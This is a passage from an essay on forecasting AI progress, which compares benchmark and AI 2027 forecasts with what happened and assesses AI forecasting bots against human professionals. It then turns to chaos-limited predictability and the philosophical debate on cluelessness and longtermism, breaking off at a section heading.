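On the five AI tests, the forecasters' ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. This is less impressive than it sounds, because more than a hundred people forecast each result, and a single unusual result would have fallen outside most of their ranges.

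Some of the accuracy was also luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the pooled forecast was within a percentage point of the actual result. Still, the survey shows that people can forecast AI test results quite well when they have advantages that the 2022 participants lacked, above all a horizon of one year.

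AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) predicted. The scenario, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress in aggregate was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so changes that the scenario fitted into ten months would take about 15. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%.

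The 65% figure is an average of widely varying results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The authors, who were grading their own forecasts, consider the second average a worse indicator and chose the less flattering 65%.

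This result is consistent with Todd's. Most forecasters expected slow progress, *AI 2027* predicted extremely fast progress, and actual progress fell in between. The scenario also had to follow a single path. Its authors chose the one they found most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts, so they thought progress would probably be slower than the scenario described.

Naam argues that the scenario was much further off about real work than a pace of 65% or 75% suggests. The scenario's figures for the length of task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability were more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. Naam finds a bigger gap because he measures messy research tasks, while the pace estimates are based mostly on tests and company finances.

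None of this tests the part of *AI 2027* beyond a threshold. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they move this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Forecasters can be roughly right about progress towards the threshold, as they were, and still be quite wrong about whether such a take-off follows.

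### Where the errors came from

Much of the underestimation has simple mechanical causes. One is that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. By early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one.

When forecasters don't know which trend will hold, choosing a value between the trends is sensible, but it will almost certainly prove too high or too low. They can account for this by giving a wide range along with the midpoint, as Cotra did in January 2026 when she forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. In March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She may have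 abandoned it too soon, because METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her median, though on a different set of tasks.

Forecasters who expect acceleration can also expect too much of it. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt found the case for very fast progress fairly compelling, and thought such progress might mean a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress sped up that year, but not nearly that much.

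The revenue forecast in the AI Digest survey went wrong in two places at once, and the two errors multiplied. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents then forecast growth of 3.4 times in a year, whereas actual growth was about 4.8 times, which is 1.4 times as much again. Together,

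1.36 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9,

and the outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. Neither error was large by itself.

Another cause was that test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they tend to rise slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated this. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial.

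This is because the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor each year on a logistic curve. If a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year, the odds go from 2/98 to 10/90, a factor of 5.4. The table compares the scores that result if the odds keep growing by that factor each year with those that result if the score keeps rising by eight percentage points a year.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
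|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds grow by the same factor | 10% | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| Score rises by the same amount | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |

FrontierMath scores followed much the same pattern as the upper row. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at the same rate for nine more months, the score would have reached about 90%, while a straight-line projection gives about 70%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

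The S-shape can also lead people to overestimate progress. Some of the respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified argued that scores of around 72% were on the steep part of the curve and would soon approach 90%, but scores stopped at 81%. A test may contain faulty or unusually hard problems, which flatten the curve before it reaches 100%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems.

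The largest errors came from assuming a wide gap between solving hard exercises and finding something new. One mathematician on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel observed that gifted teenagers spend an afternoon on Olympiad problems, using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without result. Todd, who put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%, had also expected a larger gap between FrontierMath, which has known answers, and original insight.

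That belief was reasonable, because a model can sometimes get a FrontierMath answer by guessing from an informal argument, but nobody can guess a proof. Yet the Navier–Stokes problem was solved only 14 months after the gold-medal performance at the Olympiad. The optimists on the panel had argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify the work. If they were right, the gap may well be wider in subjects where checking an idea takes a laboratory or years of experience. Forecasters who now assume there is never a gap could then make the opposite mistake.

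### Politics, culture and the economy

During a weekend workshop in 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. It is now famous among AI forecasters. Nardo (2026) reviewed its claims in the 1 December essay *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

| | *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
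|---|---|---|
| Technical and commercial | Text predictors turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, then into agents: right. The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations: right | Roughly on track |
| Political and cultural | A surge in AI propaganda: much smaller than forecast. The internet splits into ideological blocs, such as a Christian one: wrong. AI persuasion shifts people's politics: Kokotajlo says he was "probably just wrong" | China centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026: wrong; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |

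The technical successes are remarkable for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. But the comparison covers only two works, both with the same lead author, and Nardo decided which claims belonged in which group. One of the technical successes, the prediction that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they said, is at least partly cultural. Still, the result agrees with the older record, in which Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all more accurate about what machines would do than about economies and cultures.

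Nardo argues that this weakness matters more now than it used to. In Nardo's view, some forecasters had "alpha", an investor's word for returns above those of the market, because they took graphs of technical progress seriously when other people thought the conclusions sounded like science fiction. But the course of AI will increasingly depend on politics and economics. Nobody can extend a line on a graph to predict whether job losses will set off a populist backlash, whom it would target, or whether the United States and China will negotiate or race.

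Nardo cites *AI 2027* as a sign that forecasters already feel this. It commits to less than *What 2026 Looks Like* did, although a whole team spent months on it and it looked only two years ahead instead of five. It gives broad distributions over dates and has branches for different decisions by the AI companies. This is the weaker part of the argument. A single detailed story is more precise than a range of possibilities but seldom better calibrated, and the authors may just have become more careful.

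The argument also applies better to AI specialists than to forecasters in general. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so they may predict a trade dispute over chips better than they predicted MMLU scores. But most of those geopolitical questions closed within months, and the public reaction to a technology that doesn't exist yet is much harder to predict.

Forecasts about society have often expected too much change. Most of the wrong cultural predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* overestimated AI's influence on people's opinions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected concern about technology to reach more than three times its actual level. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with prizes for accuracy, forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated economic indicators, according to an analysis for Open Philanthropy. The clear exception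 is AI companies' revenue, which almost everyone underestimated.

Todd and most of the forecasters he compared himself with correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This was a success because they were watching AI improve faster than they had predicted, and could easily have concluded that the economy would follow. It shows that forecasts of AI's social effects can be accurate.

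But this success was like that of the no-change algorithm in 2022. Economies change slowly, so a forecaster who predicts that next year will resemble this one will be right nearly every year, including the year before a transformation. We can't tell from the record whether these forecasters understood why AI had so little effect or just expected things to stay the same. If they understood the reason, they might notice when that was about to change. Some questions from the 2022 tournament that close in 2030 may help to distinguish these explanations. They cover labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.

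## Whether a more capable forecaster would see further

If the people who underestimated AI did so because they knew too little or reasoned poorly, a more capable forecaster could do better, and crossing a threshold of intelligence would itself extend how far ahead anyone could forecast. But if the uncertainty was irreducible, even superhuman machines will predict the future only slightly better than people do.

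Brier scores do not separate irreducible uncertainty from ignorance, so researchers have to infer the limit of predictability from how much forecasts improve as forecasters become more capable.

### Football, baseball and films

Some of the evidence for a limit in the world, rather than in the forecaster, comes from sport. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with much simpler methods, using over 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

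Their simple football model starts from the fact that home teams win 58% of games, and adjusts for the share of its last 16 games that each team won:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share − visitors' share)/2.

Under the model, a home team that had won 12 of 16 games would have a 70.5% chance against visitors that had won 8. Las Vegas bettors can also consider injuries, weather and tactics, but this helped them very little. The root mean squared error of their forecasts of the final margin was 13.3 points, and the model's was 0.4 points (3%) higher. In baseball, the market and the model had the same error to two decimal places. For films' opening-weekend takings, a play-money market beat a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches by 6%. Compared with assuming that every film earns the average, the model removed 87% of the squared error and the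 market removed about 88.5%.

Daniel Reeves, one of the study's authors, concludes in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best people, though he allows in a footnote that this may not apply to an actual superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a similar prediction from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events because people are already close to the irreducible error.

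The study shows that bettors added little to a simple model. A more capable forecaster might still have added more, since the bettors and the model may have missed the same things. The market's film forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about two, and the data can't show how much of that error was due to chance.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that sport is a bad place to look for the limit because leagues deliberately make it unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won.

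Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and looked separately at the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The markets' advantage over the model was still small. Alexander has better evidence from Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical. Its professional forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 on the Brier score, whereas the sports markets beat it by only 0.04. Part of that difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so the difference is weak evidence that experts still have room to improve. It does show that the limit varies greatly from one kind of question to another.

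For some questions, there may be no limit to how accurate a forecaster could become. When Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, the properties of uranium already determined the answer, and a better physicist might have worked it out. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on elections and laws that could go either way.

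Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could become, on a scale where Metaculus professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Each estimate assumes that the remaining improvement will match one that forecasters or machines have already made. One is based on Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters. Another is based on chess, where the best engines can now give a top player a head start worth about 2.4 pawns. The last column gives the average probability such a forecaster would assign to events that trade at 50% on a prediction market and then happen.

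| Gain used as a guide | Highest score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines over the best people | 85 | 62% |

These numbers are very rough. Astral Codex Ten describes some of the inputs as "napkin math" and says it relied on AI for them. The chess estimate assumes that the best forecasters fall short of the ceiling by three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals. But Alexander puts Samotsvety's score anywhere from 40 to 50, which gives a ceiling between 55 and 95. There is also no particular reason to expect the gap in forecasting to resemble the gap in chess.

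Moving from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but the figure is an average and hides larger movements in both directions. Suppose that a calibrated forecaster sorts the market's 50% questions into two equal piles, and that 64% of the events in one pile happen and 36% in the other. Among the events that happen, 64% come from the first pile, so the forecaster's average for them is

0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%.

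For an average of 62%, the piles would have to be about 75% and 25%. Either forecaster would help a planner who otherwise had only a coin toss to go on, but both would still often be wrong. If Alexander is even roughly right, the best possible forecaster would be far from certain about the kinds of questions people now bet on.

### AI forecasters and professionals

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become much better at forecasting than the best humans. So far it has roughly matched them.

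Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professionals and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. It chooses the bots by their scores on other questions, and combines each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 against the professionals, the score they would get for giving a 49% chance to an event that happened and that the professionals had put at 60%. In the spring of 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer the professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, equivalent to the bots giving 59.8% instead of 60%. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of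 the time.

A tie between teams can hide differences between individuals. Four of the professionals outscored every bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. The professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in the spring and six in the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reached a similar result in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The timing was close to a forecast that Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger made in October 2025. Their *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through past scores and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

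Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different dates grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It applies much less to Metaculus, whose professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could see one another's forecasts.

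Good Judgment also raises the concern that AI systems may copy human forecasts. Some systems on ForecastBench see the current market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies people's bets will forecast only as well as they do, even if better forecasts are possible.

Parity in 2026 is therefore compatible with either view of the limit. If AI forecasters now stop improving, Reeves will look right, unless they stopped because they were copying. If they pull well ahead, the human level was not the ceiling. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, expects further progress. He notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents still can't read some web pages and sometimes misapply probability. He adds that an agent can do a week of his research in half an hour.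 But if so much extra research only brings AI level with people, more research may add little. De Neufville thinks AI makes up for worse judgement with more analysis, in which case better judgement would still help.

### Ten times better data

All these contests use mostly short-run questions. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament closed within about five months. The results may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead. In a chaotic system, for example, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially.

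Suppose the error doubles every period. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts for

log₂(E/e) periods.

Making the starting data ten times more accurate divides e by ten, which extends the forecast by log₂10, or about 3.3, doubling periods. A thousandfold improvement adds about 10 periods, and a millionfold improvement about 20. If the doubling time is a year, a millionfold improvement extends the forecast by only two decades.

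Suppose two forecasters start with errors of 1% and 0.1% of the useless level. After five years their errors are 32% and 3.2%, so the second forecaster is still much more accurate. The first forecast becomes useless after 6.6 years and the second after 10, so both are useless on a twenty-year question. A large lead on short-run questions can therefore disappear on long-run ones, which may partly explain why short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost uncorrelated with views about 2100.

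In the atmosphere, better measurement helps less than this calculation suggests. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain that very small errors grow faster than larger ones, because small, fast motions disturb the large ones. The strict meaning of the butterfly effect is that this limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however small the initial error. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by one day, the second by half a day, the third by a quarter and so on, even perfect measurement would extend it by no more than two days in total.

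AI weather models beat the best physics-based models on many measures after learning from about 40 years of data, although one earlier estimate had put the data needed for such forecasting at about 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this success to coarse training data, which leaves out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn how these motions affect large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. In the researchers' tests, forecasts from a version of the Pangu-Weather model that steps forward a day at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for a version that steps forward an hour at a time.

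The sceptics mistook a limit of one method for a limit on what can be predicted, and people who now call some social question unpredictable could be making the same mistake. But the better method improved weather forecasts within roughly the range where forecasting already worked, and it has not made next month's weather predictable.

Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors about society, and there probably isn't a single one. Some long-run quantities don't depend on the small details whose effects grow over time. No one can say whether it will rain in Paris on 1 July 2046, but the day will almost certainly be warmer than 1 January that year. A more capable forecaster might find more quantities like this, much as the weather models came to use a better coarse description of the air.

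There is very little direct evidence about AI forecasts on such a scale. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring about the systems' competence, but all three could still be wrong, and nobody can check until 2040.

### What later forecasters could add

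A more capable forecaster should improve most on questions that existing facts settle but nobody has answered yet, such as whether a technology is feasible. It should improve less on when the technology will arrive, and perhaps least on how the public will react, which may depend on events as hard to predict as the weather.

Forecasts about other minds may not improve at all, because the minds being forecast would become more capable too. A superhuman forecaster might predict people much better than people can, but it would also have to predict agents as capable as itself, and it would have the same trouble with their exact moves that one grandmaster has with another's.

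Later forecasters will also have the advantage of starting closer to the events they predict, which requires no extra intelligence. A forecast of 2046 made in 2036 leaves errors ten fewer years to grow than one made in 2026. If errors double every year, starting ten years later improves the forecast as much as making the 2026 measurements 1,024 (2¹⁰) times more accurate. This is one reason to postpone decisions that can wait.

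If a forecaster before the threshold trusts later forecasters to be calibrated and to know everything she knows now, her probability should equal the average probability she expects them to give. Fermi's 10% was consistent with a one in ten chance that the experiments would raise his estimate to nearly 100% and a nine in ten chance that they would lower it to nearly zero. Someone who says 10% today but expects these later forecasters to say 30% on average should say 30% now.

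## Whether ignorance of the far future removes the reason to plan for it

Some decisions can't wait for better forecasters, and their effects may last long past the point anyone can forecast. Philosophers call people clueless when they have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are better or worse than those of its alternatives. If people are clueless about most of what they do, planning for the world beyond a threshold may be no better than choosing at random.

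### Lenman's argument

Johann Kühberger, a musician at the cathedral in Passau, told his successor that as a child he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story to show that an act can look entirely good to a witness and still have terrible consequences decades later.

Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, used such cases to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* set out the steps. Acts that affect who will be born usually have massive consequences that nobody can trace. Many important acts directly affect who will be born, and a very large number of trivial acts help to cause others that do. For all these acts, the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total.

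Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, which delays other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which child is conceived. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

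The number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation, which counts against the suggestion by the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out exactly. Suppose that an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero, and the chance of exactly zero is only 0.8%. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800 units. If the act's foreseeable benefit is one unit, the unforeseen effects will make the act harmful overall almost half the time.

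Greaves accepts this part of the argument, concluding that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another when all their consequences are counted.

### Unknown effects that balance in expectation

People can still choose by expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the comparison, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls these simple cases. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly determine which act turns out better, but they give no reason to expect that either act will.

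This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it does lead to contradictions if applied without care. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a 50% chance, or list ten colours and give it 10%. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because people rely on it whenever they give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of landing heads. She admits that nobody has worked out the exact restrictions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple cases and harder ones, and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

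She seems right about the old lady, because each story has an exact mirror image. The symmetry is less certain for larger projects. Persson and Savulescu argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial, because harming is easier than benefiting. Their argument would favour doing nothing only if doing nothing had fewer accidental effects.

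Other replies defend consequentialism itself. Dorsey (2012) argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real external world. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* adds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can track it. Both points may be correct, but neither would help a planner who had no idea which plan was better.

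### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem in what she calls complex cases. In these, we have some reasons to think one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell ranks it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But preventing those deaths may also affect population size. More children survive, although parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. The studies that Mogensen reviews disagree about which effect is larger. Even if they agreed, a larger population might mean more environmental damage or more inventions. Foreign funding for health care could also weaken the pressure on governments to provide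 it themselves.

These opposing arguments are asymmetric. For example, the case that the world is overpopulated rests on different evidence from the case that it is underpopulated, so the fact that neither is conclusive is no reason to give each a 50% chance.

### One act, many probabilities

One response is to use imprecise credences, which represent a degree of belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose that a donation has a foreseeable benefit of 100 units. It will also have a long-run effect of 1,000 units, which may be good or bad. If q is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the expected value of donating is

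100 + 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 2,000q − 900.

Donating is better than not donating if q is above 45%. A donor who thinks the evidence allows any value of q from 40% to 60% therefore can't tell from the evidence whether donating is better.

| Probability that the long-run effect is good | Expected value of donating |
|---|---|
| 40% | −100 |
| 45% | 0 |
| 50% | +100 |
| 60% | +300 |

Some of the admissible probabilities favour donating and others favour keeping the money, so they don't settle which to do. Imprecise probabilities can still settle a choice. If the range were 46% to 60%, every probability in it would favour donating.

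Greaves considers three rules for cases without a verdict. The first permits any act unless some alternative beats it under every admissible probability, so it permits the donor to take either option. The second permits an act only if no alternative beats it under any admissible probability, so it permits neither option. Under the third, it is indeterminate whether the donor may donate. Greaves thinks the third comes closest to explaining why such choices are uncomfortable. The first two give both options the same status, and a person who knew this could simply pick one.

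She also points out that everyday choices, such as whether to have children, which job to take and whether to give up caffeine, have the same structure. Few people find these choices paralysing, so either would-be donors worry too much, or imprecise credences are not the real explanation of their discomfort.

### Mogensen on charitable giving

Mogensen applies the first of these rules, the maximality rule, to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good, has imprecise credences and follows this rule need not prefer the malaria charity.

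His argument relies on how much could be at stake in the long run. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in 10¹⁶ is worth as much as one life, so a donation that saved a life would do more harm than good if it raised the risk by more than that. Nobody can rule out a change that small in either direction.

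Mogensen doubts that donors can avoid the problem by giving directly to projects that reduce the risk of extinction. Nobody will be able to observe whether such a project improved the next million years, so donors have to rely on the kind of intuition that has a poor record when people can check it. He expects that the maximality rule will not require anyone to prefer these projects either, though he says the question needs more study.

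The argument depends on how wide a donor's range of probabilities should be. Mogensen admits that he can't prove it must be wide enough for the argument to work, and appeals to intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual advice to donors is correct, but he lacks a theory that supports it and also accounts for long-run effects and the depth of people's uncertainty.

The maximality rule also has awkward consequences, such as permitting a person to pass up a certain gain. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose a person's probability for the claim ranges from 30% to 70%. Each bet then has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the rule permits the person to refuse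 the first bet and then the second.

Another objection is that a small change in the range can change the verdict. In the donation example, the donor gets no verdict if the lowest probability is 44.9%, but must donate if it is 45.1%. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp boundary between admissible and inadmissible probabilities, and that verdicts shouldn't depend on where somebody arbitrarily draws one. This is a good objection to the maximality rule, but someone who replaces the boundary with a gradual transition still has to decide how much weight to give the probabilities near the edge.

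The orthodox Bayesian reply is that the donor should settle on one best estimate, however uncomfortable that is. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains the discomfort as a sign that more evidence could easily change the estimate. On this view, a donor whose best estimate is 50% should act on the expected value of +100. But if research would move the estimate to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances, the donor should do the research first. The donor would keep the money at 30% and make a donation worth 500 at 70%, so waiting has an expected value of 250, minus the cost of the research. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against always picking a single number, because sometimes we should judge neither outcome more likely without judging them equally likely.

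Precise estimates at least give an answer, but the answer is only as good as the estimate. The record of long-range forecasts gives little reason to trust anyone's number for an effect centuries away, and a made-up 50% doesn't show that the effect is neutral.

### How long an effect lasts

Even if a planner knows which way an act pushes the future, later events may undo the effect. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, modeled how much this matters. Longtermism is the view that people should choose actions mainly for their possible effects on the very distant future.

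Suppose that an act brings about a good state of the world worth one unit a year, and that each year there is a chance r that some event erases the difference the act made. The chance that the difference is still there after t years is (1 − r)^t, so the total expected value is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r.

At an erasure rate of 1% a year, the total is 100 units, and 99% of it arrives within about 460 years. At a rate of one in a million a year, the total is a million units, and less than 0.05% of it arrives in the first 460 years. The chance that the effect remains after a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000 at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one.

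Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries produces about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. Spending it on preventing pandemics slightly raises the chance that humanity will survive the next thousand years. The model counts only what happens after that, and gives the pandemic work an expected value of

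p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral runs from t = 0, a thousand years from now, to t_f. The part in square brackets is the yearly value of civilisation at time t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has yet erased the effect.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that humanity survives the first thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
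| v_e | Value produced on Earth each year | 600,000 units |
| v_s | Value produced around each settled star each year | 30,000 units |
| n | Number of stars within a given distance of Earth | From astronomy |
| s | Speed at which people settle space | A tenth of the speed of light |
| t_l | When settlement begins | t = 0 |
| t_f | When the value ends | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Yearly rate of erasing events | Varied |

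Tarsney bases p on a deliberately pessimistic guess that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on survival, it would raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that time, so it would raise the chance by two trillionths of a percentage point.

There are two kinds of erasing events, after which the pandemic work no longer makes a difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the work had saved. Or, if humanity had died out without the work, another intelligent species could have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place.

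Tarsney also considers a future in which people never leave the solar system. This removes the term for other stars and lowers t_f to 500 million years. The next table gives the value of the pandemic work as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Erasure rate per year | People stay in the solar system | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
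| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | Over 100 billion |

The pandemic work breaks even at an erasure rate of about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years, if people settle the stars. If they stay at home, the break-even rate is about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. The gap is large because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. While settlement is spreading through the Milky Way, an erasure rate ten times lower can make the work 10,000 times more valuable.

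The break-even rates are sensitive to the other inputs. If a million dollars lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to produce a hundred times as much value as it does today, the stay-at-home rate would be 500,000 times higher, at 0.006. Tarsney thinks a civilisation confined to one planet could realistically stay below that rate.

### Betting on the lowest erasure rate

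Nobody knows the erasure rate, and averaging over the possibilities favours the low ones. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. In the simple sum, the expected total is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 units.

About 99% of this comes from a possibility with only a 1% chance of being true. Tarsney (2023) describes the same effect differently in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. If nothing has erased a difference for a very long time, the rate of events that would erase it is probably low.

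Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In one scenario, people build computers around stars and run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives on each, compared with the 300 million people per star that he usually assumes. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the scenario's probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make it irrelevant even with payoffs that large. Tarsney considers this overconfident, but he concedes that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

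The model also assumes precise probabilities, so it doesn't address Mogensen's argument. p is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative, for example if research on dangerous viruses leads to an accidental release. At an erasure rate of one in a million, a planner whose admissible values of p include both 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and −2 × 10⁻¹⁴ would find that the work was worth either 47 million times the value of the health programmes or −47 million times that value. A larger future would widen the gap between these estimates but would not settle whether the work helps or harms.

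### How many acts have lasting effects

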